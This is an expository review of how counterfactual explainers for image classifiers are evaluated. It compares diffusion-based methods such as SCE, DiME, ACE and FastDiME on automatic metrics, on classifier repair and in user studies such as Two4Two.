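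Each image in the synthetic Square dataset shows a small square on a plain background. Four numbers describe the image completely: the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. The label depends on whether the square is bright, but bright squares usually appear on bright backgrounds. The background fills most of the image and never moves, so a classifier learns its brightness more easily than the square's.

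Camelyon17 consists of microscope images of tissue, some of it cancerous. Bender and colleagues selected images so that the malignant ones came from one hospital and the benign ones from another, whose scanner and stains leave visible traces. Nobody can list every difference between the hospitals, so the researchers trained an oracle on the full dataset, which lacks this correlation. They then described each image by two numbers, the oracle's outputs for tissue type and hospital.

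A classifier doesn't necessarily use a correlation planted in its data. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, checked this on three of these datasets by averaging accuracy over four equally weighted groups. For the faces, the groups were smiling and serious faces, each with and without the tag. The classifiers scored 51.1% on Square, 51.3% on the tagged faces and 55.3% on Camelyon17. A classifier that followed only the background, the tag or the hospital would score 50%. The experimenters therefore have good evidence of what these classifiers base their decisions on.

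### The metrics

The flip rate is again the number of flips divided by the number of attempts:

$$\text{FR}=\frac{N_{\text{flipped}}}{N_{\text{total}}}.$$

All the other scores for the images use only the counterfactuals that flipped. The non-adversarial rate tests fidelity with a copy of the classifier, which the experimenters train to imitate the original from different random starting weights:

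$$\text{NA}=\frac{N_{\text{flipped\_true}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}.$$

The numerator counts the counterfactuals that flip both the classifier's prediction and the copy's. Unlike the oracle score of Hvilshøj and colleagues, this rate does not penalise an explanation for exposing a spurious correlation. If a dog classifier relies on collars, a good copy does too, so removing the collar flips both predictions and counts as a success. But the copy may fail to reproduce the classifier's reliance on a minor feature, and the score then counts a correct explanation as adversarial.

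The dominant rate also concerns fidelity. It applies where two features compete, such as the background and the square:

$$\text{DR}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{true}}$ is how often the dominant feature outweighs its competitor, and $R_{\text{actual}}$ is how often the counterfactuals change the dominant feature. If the background dominates for 80% of the images and changes in 60% of the counterfactuals, the rate is 75%. A rate above 100% means that the explainer changes the dominant feature more often than that feature dominates, so a higher rate is not always better.

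For understandability, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the descriptions of the original and the counterfactual. Then

$$\text{Sparsity}=1-\frac{\text{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)},$$

where the average leaves out the largest entry. If the four Square factors change by 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the average of the smaller changes is 0.067 and the sparsity is 0.92. Equal changes to all four would give 0. The score ignores the overall size of the change, so a background that darkens invisibly while nothing else moves gets a perfect 1.

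The measure of sufficiency compares two counterfactuals for the same image:

$$\text{Diversity}=1-\text{CosSim}(\Delta_1,\Delta_2).$$

Two changes in the same direction score 0, perpendicular changes score 1 and opposite changes score 2. Bex also compares directions, but it counts the distinct changes an explainer finds, so a third or fourth can still raise its score. An opposite change adds one point to that count, the same as a perpendicular one. Irrelevant changes can inflate both scores.

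### Four diffusion-based explainers

All four explainers in the comparison use diffusion models. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME, which partly covers the photograph with noise and then removes the noise in steps. DiME produces a clean image at every step so that the classifier's gradient can guide the next one. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) introduced ACE, which runs an adversarial attack through a diffusion filter and then restores the regions that did not need to change.

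Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) proposed FastDiME in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. It replaces DiME's repeated image generation with a quick estimate of the clean image and confines changes to a mask that it repeatedly updates. They report a twentyfold increase in speed. SCE builds on ACE but follows the gradient of a smoother copy of the classifier, undoes unneeded changes at every step, and prevents each new counterfactual from repeating the changes in earlier ones.

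The table gives the results, in percent, for the datasets with a planted correlation. The classifier is a ResNet-18. Gain, in the last column, is the share of the classifier's errors that disappears after retraining with the counterfactuals.

| Images | Explainer | Flip rate | NA | DR | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile with tag | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 72.5 | 30.9 | 69.6 |
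| | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 86.6 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 29.3 | 1.8 | 37.8 |
| Square | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 | 87.9 | 1.6 | −3.3 |
| | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Camelyon17 | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 58.0 | 33.6 | 22.0 |
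| | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 55.2 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 2.1 | 45.9 | 8.3 | −3.8 |
| | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 12.8 | 55.0 | 18.6 | 7.0 |

SCE has the highest diversity and the highest gain on all three. Its advantage is largest on Square, where the correct explanation is a large enough change to the background that a penalty on pixel changes discourages it. DiME flipped the prediction for nearly a third of the images, but its dominant rate of zero indicates that the background was never the dominant change.

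ACE's results on Square show how scoring only the images a method flips can mislead. ACE has the best non-adversarial rate and the best sparsity, but it flipped only 3.4% of the images. Bender and colleagues write that SCE had the best non-adversarial rate in five of their six settings, which is true only if one disregards ACE's result on Square.

Multiplying the flip rate by the non-adversarial rate gives the share of all attempts that produced a non-adversarial flip, which is a fairer measure. By this measure, SCE's lead on Camelyon17 shrinks to six percentage points, with 53% against 47% for FastDiME. On the ordinary smile photographs, SCE comes last at 75%, behind ACE at 97%, DiME at 91% and FastDiME at 78%. On blond hair, SCE leads again, with 89% against 59% for DiME. ACE and DiME therefore remain good choices for flipping a smile classifier, but their success there is poor evidence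 of how well they perform on harder tasks.

The remaining setting repeats the tag experiment with a vision transformer. SCE again had the largest gain, but that gain fell from 69.6% to 30.9%, and its non-adversarial rate fell from 100% to 63.9%. Bender and colleagues call SCE's performance fairly stable across the two models, which is true of its rank but not of these figures.

### Removing parts of SCE

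To find out which parts of SCE matter, Bender and colleagues removed them one at a time on Square:

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | NA | DR | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| Without the diffusion filter | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 32.8 |
| Without the sparsity steps | 100.0 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 61.7 | 6.5 | 68.7 |
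| Without smoothing | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| Without the block on repeats | 98.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 7.4 | 89.9 |

Without smoothing, SCE, like ACE, flips almost no predictions. The original classifier's gradient apparently gives the search too little guidance to move from a dark background to a bright one. Much of SCE's lead on Square therefore comes from its ability to flip predictions at all.

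Blocking repeats raises diversity from 7.4 to 95.5 but adds only 3.5 points to the gain. Bender and colleagues argue that sufficiency matters because it helps repair classifiers, and this experiment only weakly supports that argument. However, Square has only one planted fault, so a second reason is of little use. A dataset with two or three spurious features would be a better test.

### The same people built the test and the winner

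Each part of SCE corresponds to one of the scores. The restoration steps favour sparsity, and the block on repeats favours diversity. Stefanowski criticises researchers who build a property into their explainer and then measure it, and that criticism applies here too. The mechanisms work as intended, but the scores don't independently establish that users need these properties.

The non-adversarial rate may favor SCE. SCE searches with a distilled copy of the classifier, a network trained to imitate it, and the test suite checks the result with another distilled copy. The copies start from different weights, so SCE can't just exploit quirks of one network. But if distillation tends to smooth away the same details in both, SCE gets an advantage over the other explainers. A check with several independently trained classifiers that follow the same known rule would be more convincing.

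Flip rates also depend on an explainer's settings. Jeanneret and colleagues found that DiME flipped only 41% of the sharper CelebA-HQ faces with its default settings, but 97% after they increased the weight on the new label. They also report success rates of at least 95% for ACE on all their own datasets. The low flip rates on Square and the tagged faces may therefore be partly due to settings chosen for other images, and a developer of one of these explainers might get better results with it.

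Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues also object, in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, that evaluation procedures for counterfactual explainers vary widely and often consist only of inspecting individual examples or running small user studies. They propose a common framework with a minimal set of metrics. A newer explainer, *MaskDiME* (2026), uses the classifier's gradient to choose which regions of an image may change. Square would be a good test of whether such a mask can expand to cover a whole background.

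### Repairing the classifier

The gain measures the accuracy of a retrained classifier, so it depends less on a definition of a good explanation. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure behind it, counterfactual knowledge distillation. A "Clever Hans" classifier, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, gets the right answers from spurious clues.

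Suppose an explainer removes a terrier's collar and the classifier no longer labels the picture "dog". A teacher, which may be a person or an oracle, judges whether the animal itself has changed. It has not, so the picture goes into the training data with the label "dog". If the terrier has become a cat, the teacher rejects the picture as uninformative. The experimenter then retrains the classifier on the enlarged collection and may repeat the whole cycle. The final score is

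$$\text{Gain}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{after}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{before}}}{\text{Err}_{\text{before}}},$$

with accuracy measured on images without the planted correlation. A rise from 51.1% to 94.5% removes 43.4 of 48.9 points of error, a gain of 88.8%.

The idea grew out of a problem in toxicology. A classifier had to distinguish two stages of follicles, the structures around egg cells, in slices of rat ovaries. Biologists tell the stages apart by the layers of cells around the egg. Heatmaps did not reveal which feature the classifier used, but counterfactuals made the follicles larger or smaller, which suggested that it relied on size. In later experiments by Bender, Delzer and colleagues, the repair raised accuracy on such images from 65.9% to 83.9%. The best rival repair method reached 79.8%, even though it had information about which images contained the misleading feature.

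They also swapped the explainer while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The table shows the resulting accuracy in percent. The row for random edits comes from a comparison in the same paper, in which a diffusion model varies the training images without an explainer or a teacher.

| Source of the added images | Square | Smile with tag | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 51.4 | 55.3 |
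| Random diffusion edits | 54.9 | 63.1 | 55.3 |
| SCE | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| FastDiME | 88.1 | 60.6 | 50.8 |
| DiME | 51.1 | 62.1 | 48.4 |
| ACE | 51.1 | 79.4 | 55.3 |

On the tagged faces, DiME and FastDiME improved the classifier slightly less than random edits did. A positive gain is therefore weak evidence that an explanation was informative unless the experimenter compares it with the gain from adding images that explain nothing. The result also depends on the teacher. In another experiment on Square, a teacher that accepted and rejected counterfactuals at random reduced the classifier to chance accuracy.

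ACE practically ties with SCE on the tagged faces, although the June paper gave it a gain of 37.8% against 69.6%. The change for FastDiME on Square is more striking, from a gain of −3.3% in June to the 75.7% implied by the accuracies in this table. A third paper, from January 2026, gives 8.8%. Its spurious feature agrees with the label in 98% of the images, which with balanced labels is the same correlation of 0.96 as here, and its classifier also starts at 51.1% accuracy. SCE's lead on Square looks secure because it comes first in all three papers, but the order of the other explainers does not look secure.

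### Disentangled diffusion autoencoders

That third paper is *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* by Bender and Morik (2026). Its explainer, DiDAE, is designed to be faster than diffusion-based searches such as SCE, which needs about 50 seconds per counterfactual on a high-end graphics processor. At that speed, repairing a classifier with thousands of counterfactuals is slow.

DiDAE avoids the search. A large pre-trained network turns the photograph into a list of numbers $z$, and a dictionary divides the space of these lists into directions $v_k$, each of which should correspond to one visible property. Bender and Morik approximate the classifier by a linear score $w^{T}z$ and move along a single direction:

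$$z'=z-2\,\frac{w^{T}z}{w^{T}v_k}\,v_k.$$

Substituting this into the score gives $w^{T}z'=-w^{T}z$, so the sign always flips. A diffusion model then generates the image for $z'$. If the score is 0.8 and changes by 0.5 for each unit of hair colour, the hair colour has to change by 3.2 units. For a property with a slope of only 0.01, the same formula requires a change of 160 units, probably far beyond what the diffusion model can generate. Since the formula can force a flip along almost any direction, the flip itself is weak evidence of which property matters, and the size of the required change is better evidence.

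DiDAE produced about 64 counterfactuals per second on Square and 12 on faces, compared with 3 and 1.25 for FastDiME. Its best gain on Square was 82.6%, a little below SCE's 88.8%. However, the network that encoded the Square images had learned to predict the four true factors, so DiDAE worked in a space that already separated the background from the square, an advantage it does not have with photographs.

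On CelebA faces, with a blond-hair classifier that relied partly on gender, the results were much closer together:

| Explainer | Non-adversarial flips, share of all attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SCE | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| DiDAE | 42.0% | 20.4% |
| ACE | 26.5% | 19.9% |
| DiME | 20.0% | 18.3% |
| FastDiME | 12.0% | −5.6% |

SCE produced more than four times as many non-adversarial flips as DiME but removed only 5 percentage points more of the errors. The fidelity score ranks the explainers in the same order as the repair test but greatly exaggerates the practical difference between the top four. None of them removed even a quarter of the errors, so the success on Square doesn't carry over to a naturally occurring spurious correlation in photographs.

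Unlike SCE, DiDAE can also explain a simple linear classifier built on a pre-trained network. For blond hair, the repair raised such a classifier's accuracy from 55.0% to 72.3%. A simpler remedy, which deletes the misleading direction from the network's description of each image, reached 66.8%.

### What an oracle teacher leaves out

Bender and colleagues describe the gain as a reproducible simulation of a study with people. The simulated user is an oracle trained on data without the spurious correlation. As Bender and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper, anyone who had such data could train a sound classifier on it directly. The oracle also only labels the new image and doesn't have to identify what changed, so a change too faint for a person to notice can still contribute to the gain. The repair test therefore measures how useful the counterfactuals are as training data, but barely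 measures how understandable they are.

Human teachers partly fill this gap. The 2023 experiments included a dataset of faces in which brightness predicted hair colour. A person who judged pairs of these faces repaired the classifier about as well as the oracle did. But the teacher is asked whether the hair is still blond, and can answer without noticing that the brightness has changed. In one published example, Bender and colleagues found it hard to see what the explainer had altered, although the accuracy figures showed that the repair had worked.

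## Studies that ask people

Retraining on counterfactuals can improve a classifier even if nobody understands them. Only an experiment with people can show whether they learn anything from an explanation, and such experiments are rare. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations. Fewer than a third included any test with users, and only 7% compared rival methods. Most user studies have also used tabular data rather than images.

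Some studies ask people to rate explanations, some test whether people can work out what a classifier relies on, and some use explanations to teach people a task. An explainer can do well in one kind of study and badly in another.

### Finding a bias in synthetic animals

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can identify the attributes a classifier uses. They built Two4Two, a program that draws abstract animals from eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One animal, Peeky, has a pair of legs moved toward the middle of its body, while the other, Stretchy, has that pair moved outward. A number from 0 to 1 gives the position of the legs. Between 0.48 and 0.52 the two animals are equally common, so using other attributes can help the classifier tell them apart.

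Colour is one such clue, because in the ambiguous range Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Block shape is also correlated with the label, but only when the legs already make the answer clear. Most obvious Peekies have cubic blocks and most obvious Stretchies have rounded ones. Background colour and posture are unrelated to the label.

To find out what the classifier had actually learned, the researchers changed one attribute at a time and recorded the effect on its output:

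| Attribute | Predictions flipped | $R^2$ | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.933 | relevant |
| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 0.751 | relevant |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.307 | relevant |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 | irrelevant |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.000 | irrelevant |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the classifier's score explained by a straight-line relation with the attribute. Bending the animal flipped almost as many predictions as changing its blocks, but in no consistent direction, so Sixt and colleagues count posture as irrelevant. The rule is reasonable, but a participant who called posture relevant would have been partly right.

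Each participant saw 50 images in ten rows of five, under one of three conditions. In the counterfactual condition, each row showed an animal changing gradually from one the classifier confidently labelled Peeky to one it confidently labelled Stretchy. The classifier was an invertible network, which can turn an image $x$ into a list of features $z=\varphi(x)$ and turn the list back into an image. Its score was $w^{T}z+b$, so the researchers could make a counterfactual without a search:

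$$\tilde{x}=\varphi^{-1}(z+\alpha w).$$

This changes the score by $\alpha w^{T}w$, and a larger $\alpha$ gives a larger change.

In the concept condition, participants saw images with highlighted regions, which corresponded to patterns an algorithm had found in the network's internal activity. The baseline showed ordinary images without explanations, arranged in five columns by the classifier's score, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy.

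Participants marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. The researchers collected answers from 240 people and kept 192, after excluding those whose written reasons were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Attribute | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Plain images (71 people) | Concepts (59 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
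| Position of the legs | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Colour of the animal | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Shape of the blocks | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background colour | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| All five | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the concept explanations misled people. Of the participants who saw them, 81.4% called the background relevant and only 45.8% called the legs relevant. Many had expected the explanations to highlight a relevant feature by itself, but a highlighted region cannot separate an animal's colour from its shape.

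Sixt and colleagues predicted that counterfactuals would work better than the plain images, but the overall difference was only 3.7 percentage points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.441). Counterfactuals helped people recognise that the legs and the colour mattered, but made them worse at dismissing the background. These differences were significant, but the researchers had not preregistered the tests for single attributes, so they are weaker evidence than the overall result.

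The exclusions may also have favoured the counterfactuals. The researchers removed 18 of the 80 people who saw counterfactuals but only 9 of the 80 who saw plain images. If counterfactuals are harder to understand, removing the people who misunderstood them hides some of that difficulty.

To explain the errors about the background, the researchers trained another network to measure how much each attribute changed along a row of counterfactuals. The position of the legs changed by 0.662 on average and the background by only 0.045. In the counterfactual group, 29 participants wrote that they saw no change in the background. Another 21 noticed one, and 12 of those concluded that the background mattered, which would account for nearly all the wrong answers. Such a small change would hardly affect a distance score. On Bex, several explainers changed almost every attribute at once, and this experiment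 suggests that even faint side effects of that kind can mislead people.

### Why plain images are hard to beat

A developer can make the baseline for any classifier by running it on some images and sorting them by score. Most automatic benchmarks compare explainers only with one another, so people may learn no more from the winner than from the sorted images. Bex has a demanding standard for explainers to aim at in Informed Search. The sorted images provide a minimum, which the counterfactuals in this study did not clearly exceed.

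About 41% of the people who used the baseline missed the effect of colour. Many participants in all three groups reasoned that colour could not matter because both kinds of animal came in both colours, and most of these participants missed the effect. Those who thought in terms of likelihood coped better with the exceptions. A row of images in which one animal changes colour as the classifier's prediction changes makes such an effect easier to see.

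Sorted images show which attributes correlate with the classifier's score but not which ones affect it, a weakness this experiment could not reveal. If a dog classifier ignored collars, most of the collars would still appear at the "dog" end of the grid, because dogs wear them. In this version of Two4Two, every attribute correlated with the label also influenced the classifier, so a participant who reported only the correlations would have answered all five questions correctly. A harder test for the baseline would include an attribute that is correlated with the label but ignored by the classifier. A good counterfactual would not change that attribute.

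The near tie therefore shows only that counterfactuals are not automatically more useful than examples. Other studies with a control group also had mixed results. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by Cai and co-workers in which 1,150 people drew everyday objects for a classifier to recognise. When the classifier made a mistake, seeing other drawings of the same object raised people's ratings of how well they understood the system, but seeing similar drawings of different objects, a kind of counterfactual, did not. One possible reason is that some people saw examples from three different classes at once.

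Vaeth and colleagues say they are convinced that showing users a diverse set of counterfactuals should greatly improve understanding, but they did not evaluate diversity.

Another study of images, by Akula and co-workers, reported that explanations improved results by 30% to 40% over no explanation. Delaney and colleagues point out that the study spread 20 machine-learning experts over ten conditions, so the result for each explainer came from two people. On tabular data, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that ordinary counterfactuals did not significantly improve people's understanding of the model or the trust they showed in it. Counterfactuals that gave intervals instead of single values improved both.

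### Do automatic scores predict ratings?

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared automatic scores with people's opinions, using data from tables rather than images. The classifiers predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, and whether a patient had heart disease. A participant might read that the classifier would have called a mushroom edible if its smell had been different. Such an explanation is much easier to understand than a faint change to a photograph, so the results may not carry over to images.

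The researchers selected 85 counterfactuals from Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype explainer, and 167 people each rated 12 of them. Participants judged whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers averaged them into a single quality score.

They then calculated seven automatic scores, including the number of changed entries, the distance from the original and agreement with a second classifier. Only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score over all 85 explanations. It compares the counterfactual's distance to training examples of the new class with its distance to those of the nearest other class. The correlation was 0.307, so the trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in quality. The other six correlations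 were weaker than 0.1.

The results also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, the number and size of the changes had moderate to strong negative correlations with several ratings. Diversity, which here means that the changed features are unrelated to one another, also correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms, but positively for obesity. Completeness, the share of the model's most important features that the counterfactual changed, correlated positively with ratings for obesity too. For heart disease, no score correlated significantly with any rating.

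However, it isn't certain which explanations people preferred. The rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. They interpret the mushroom results as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is correct only if higher numbers meant better ratings. Reversing the scale would change the direction of the correlations but not their strength.

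Researchers often report several scores together, hoping that each measures something the others don't. To test this, Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores with five kinds of statistical model and measured how well each model predicted ratings that weren't used to fit it. They report the results as $R^2$, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average rating, and a negative value is worse than that. Linear models averaged −1.253 and random forests, the best of the five, averaged −0.474. In the example they examine most closely, satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the best random forest used three scores and reached 0.33. Performance declined beyond three or four scores.

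Adding metrics therefore did not improve the prediction of human ratings, partly because the sample was small. Each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations, and a model with seven inputs can easily fit the noise in so few cases. The researchers calculated that reliably detecting an $R^2$ of 0.15 would take about 89 explanations per dataset. The explanations also received similar ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the four-point scale, which left little variation to predict. The study gives good reason to doubt that any of these scores can replace human ratings, but it cannot rule out a modest relationship. Because it tested only one explainer, it also cannot show whether the scores would rank different explainers correctly.

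Proximity did somewhat better in a study of loan applications, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025). Twenty people chose between pairs of counterfactuals for rejected applicants and preferred the closer one in 63.81% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Their reasons varied, as some would rather change jobs than borrow less and others preferred the opposite. These preferences concern what to do after a rejection, so they give little information about whether anyone understood the classifier.

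*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses ratings from 206 people, who scored 30 scenarios for satisfaction, trust, fairness and five other qualities. The ratings can show which qualities people associate with a satisfying explanation, but a participant can give an explanation the highest score on every scale and still be wrong about what the model does.

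### Teaching people to recognise birds

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, used counterfactuals to teach people to distinguish similar species of bird. Their explainer does not generate a new picture. It takes photographs of two species and divides the network's internal description of each into a 7 × 7 grid of cells. It then replaces a cell from one bird with a cell from the other, choosing the pair that maximises

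$$\log g_{c'}+\lambda\log \mathcal{L}_s.$$

Here $g_{c'}$ is the classifier's probability for the other species after the replacement. The second term, $\mathcal{L}_s$, is high when both cells show the same part of a bird, according to a separate network, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. Without this term, the explainer might replace a wing with a head, which would be hard for a learner to interpret.

The researchers hired 25 online workers and used 155 pairs of species, calling them only "class A" and "class B". For each pair, a worker first saw ten test photographs and answered "don't know" to all of them. The worker then studied ten pairs of training photographs, with everything blurred except the regions the explainer had selected, and finally classified the same ten test photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for this explainer and two earlier ones:

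| Explainer | Random training pairs | Selected training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5 | 82.1 |
| SCOUT | 77.4 | 62.8 |
| Goyal and co-workers | 76.7 | 64.3 |

The selected pairs were those on which the new explainer had the largest advantage at matching parts of the birds. They show that people learn poorly from explanations with mismatched parts, but the comparison favours the new explainer by design. The random pairs are the fair test, and on them the new explainer leads SCOUT by 3.1 percentage points. If workers completed each of the 155 tasks once per explainer, that lead is about two standard errors, even if every answer is treated as independent.

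None of the workers were trained on photographs without explanations. An earlier study by Goyal and colleagues did include such a group, which scored 71.1%, against 77.8% for people who saw counterfactual regions. But that study had only 26 participants, and Delaney and colleagues note that its differences were not statistically significant. It is therefore still unclear how much counterfactuals help beyond studying the photographs alone.

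The experiment also shows how learning about birds differs from learning about a classifier. To keep the comparison fair, Vandenhende and colleagues used only one photograph of the other species for each explanation. In their automatic tests, this version of their explainer needed 6.8 replacements on average to flip the prediction, compared with 5.5 for the explainer of Goyal and co-workers. The workers saw only the first replacement, which usually would not have flipped the prediction by itself. They still learned slightly more from Vandenhende and colleagues' explainer, probably because comparing two beaks is easier than comparing a beak with a wing.

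If a classifier recognised a seabird by the water behind it, an explainer that selected the beak would score better on this test than one that faithfully selected the water.

### The case for automatic tests

Researchers who prefer automatic tests argue that people favor explanations that look plausible, whether or not they describe the classifier accurately. This is partly why Bender and colleagues measure how much a classifier improves after retraining. They want to rank explanations that help repair the classifier above those that a user "merely expects".

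In an experiment on what people expect from these explanations, Delaney and colleagues gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had misread, along with the correct and incorrect labels. The students edited each image so that the classifier would label it correctly. They made larger changes than three of the four explainers in the comparison, and their edited images looked more like typical examples of the correct digit. The half who were told to make the smallest possible changes made smaller edits than the other students, but still larger ones than the three explainers. In a pilot study with five people and simple drawings, participants added rotor blades to a helicopter that the classifier had mistaken for a mushroom.

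Delaney and colleagues treat these edits as the ground truth for counterfactual explanations. The edits are good evidence against using small pixel changes as a measure of what people find plausible. But the students knew only the two labels, not what had caused the mistake, so they edited the digit to match their own idea of a five. If the classifier had misread the digit because of a stray mark in the corner, the right explanation would erase the mark, but a benchmark based on the students' edits could penalise that explanation.

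Approval can also be a poor sign of understanding. Delaney and colleagues describe a study of an app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Counterfactuals did not help users predict the right answer, and users followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. In pilot studies for Two4Two, participants judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so Sixt and colleagues instead asked participants which attributes the classifier used.

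The objection is strong against ratings but much weaker against questions whose answers the experimenter can check. In the Two4Two study, the correct answers came from the classifier's measured behaviour, so participants lost points if they believed a plausible but false explanation. The judges in the DiVE study had the narrower task of saying whether an attribute was present in the picture.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, describes another test of this kind. Participants studied a classifier's decisions using highlighted image regions, then predicted its output on new images. Their predictions were worse with uninformative highlights than with no explanation. Asking participants to rate the explanations might not have revealed this harm, because people can be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them.

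Automatic tests can also miss this kind of harm. The faint background changes in the Two4Two counterfactuals led 12 people to a false conclusion about the classifier. An oracle that checked only whether each animal was still a Peeky would have returned the same result with or without those changes.
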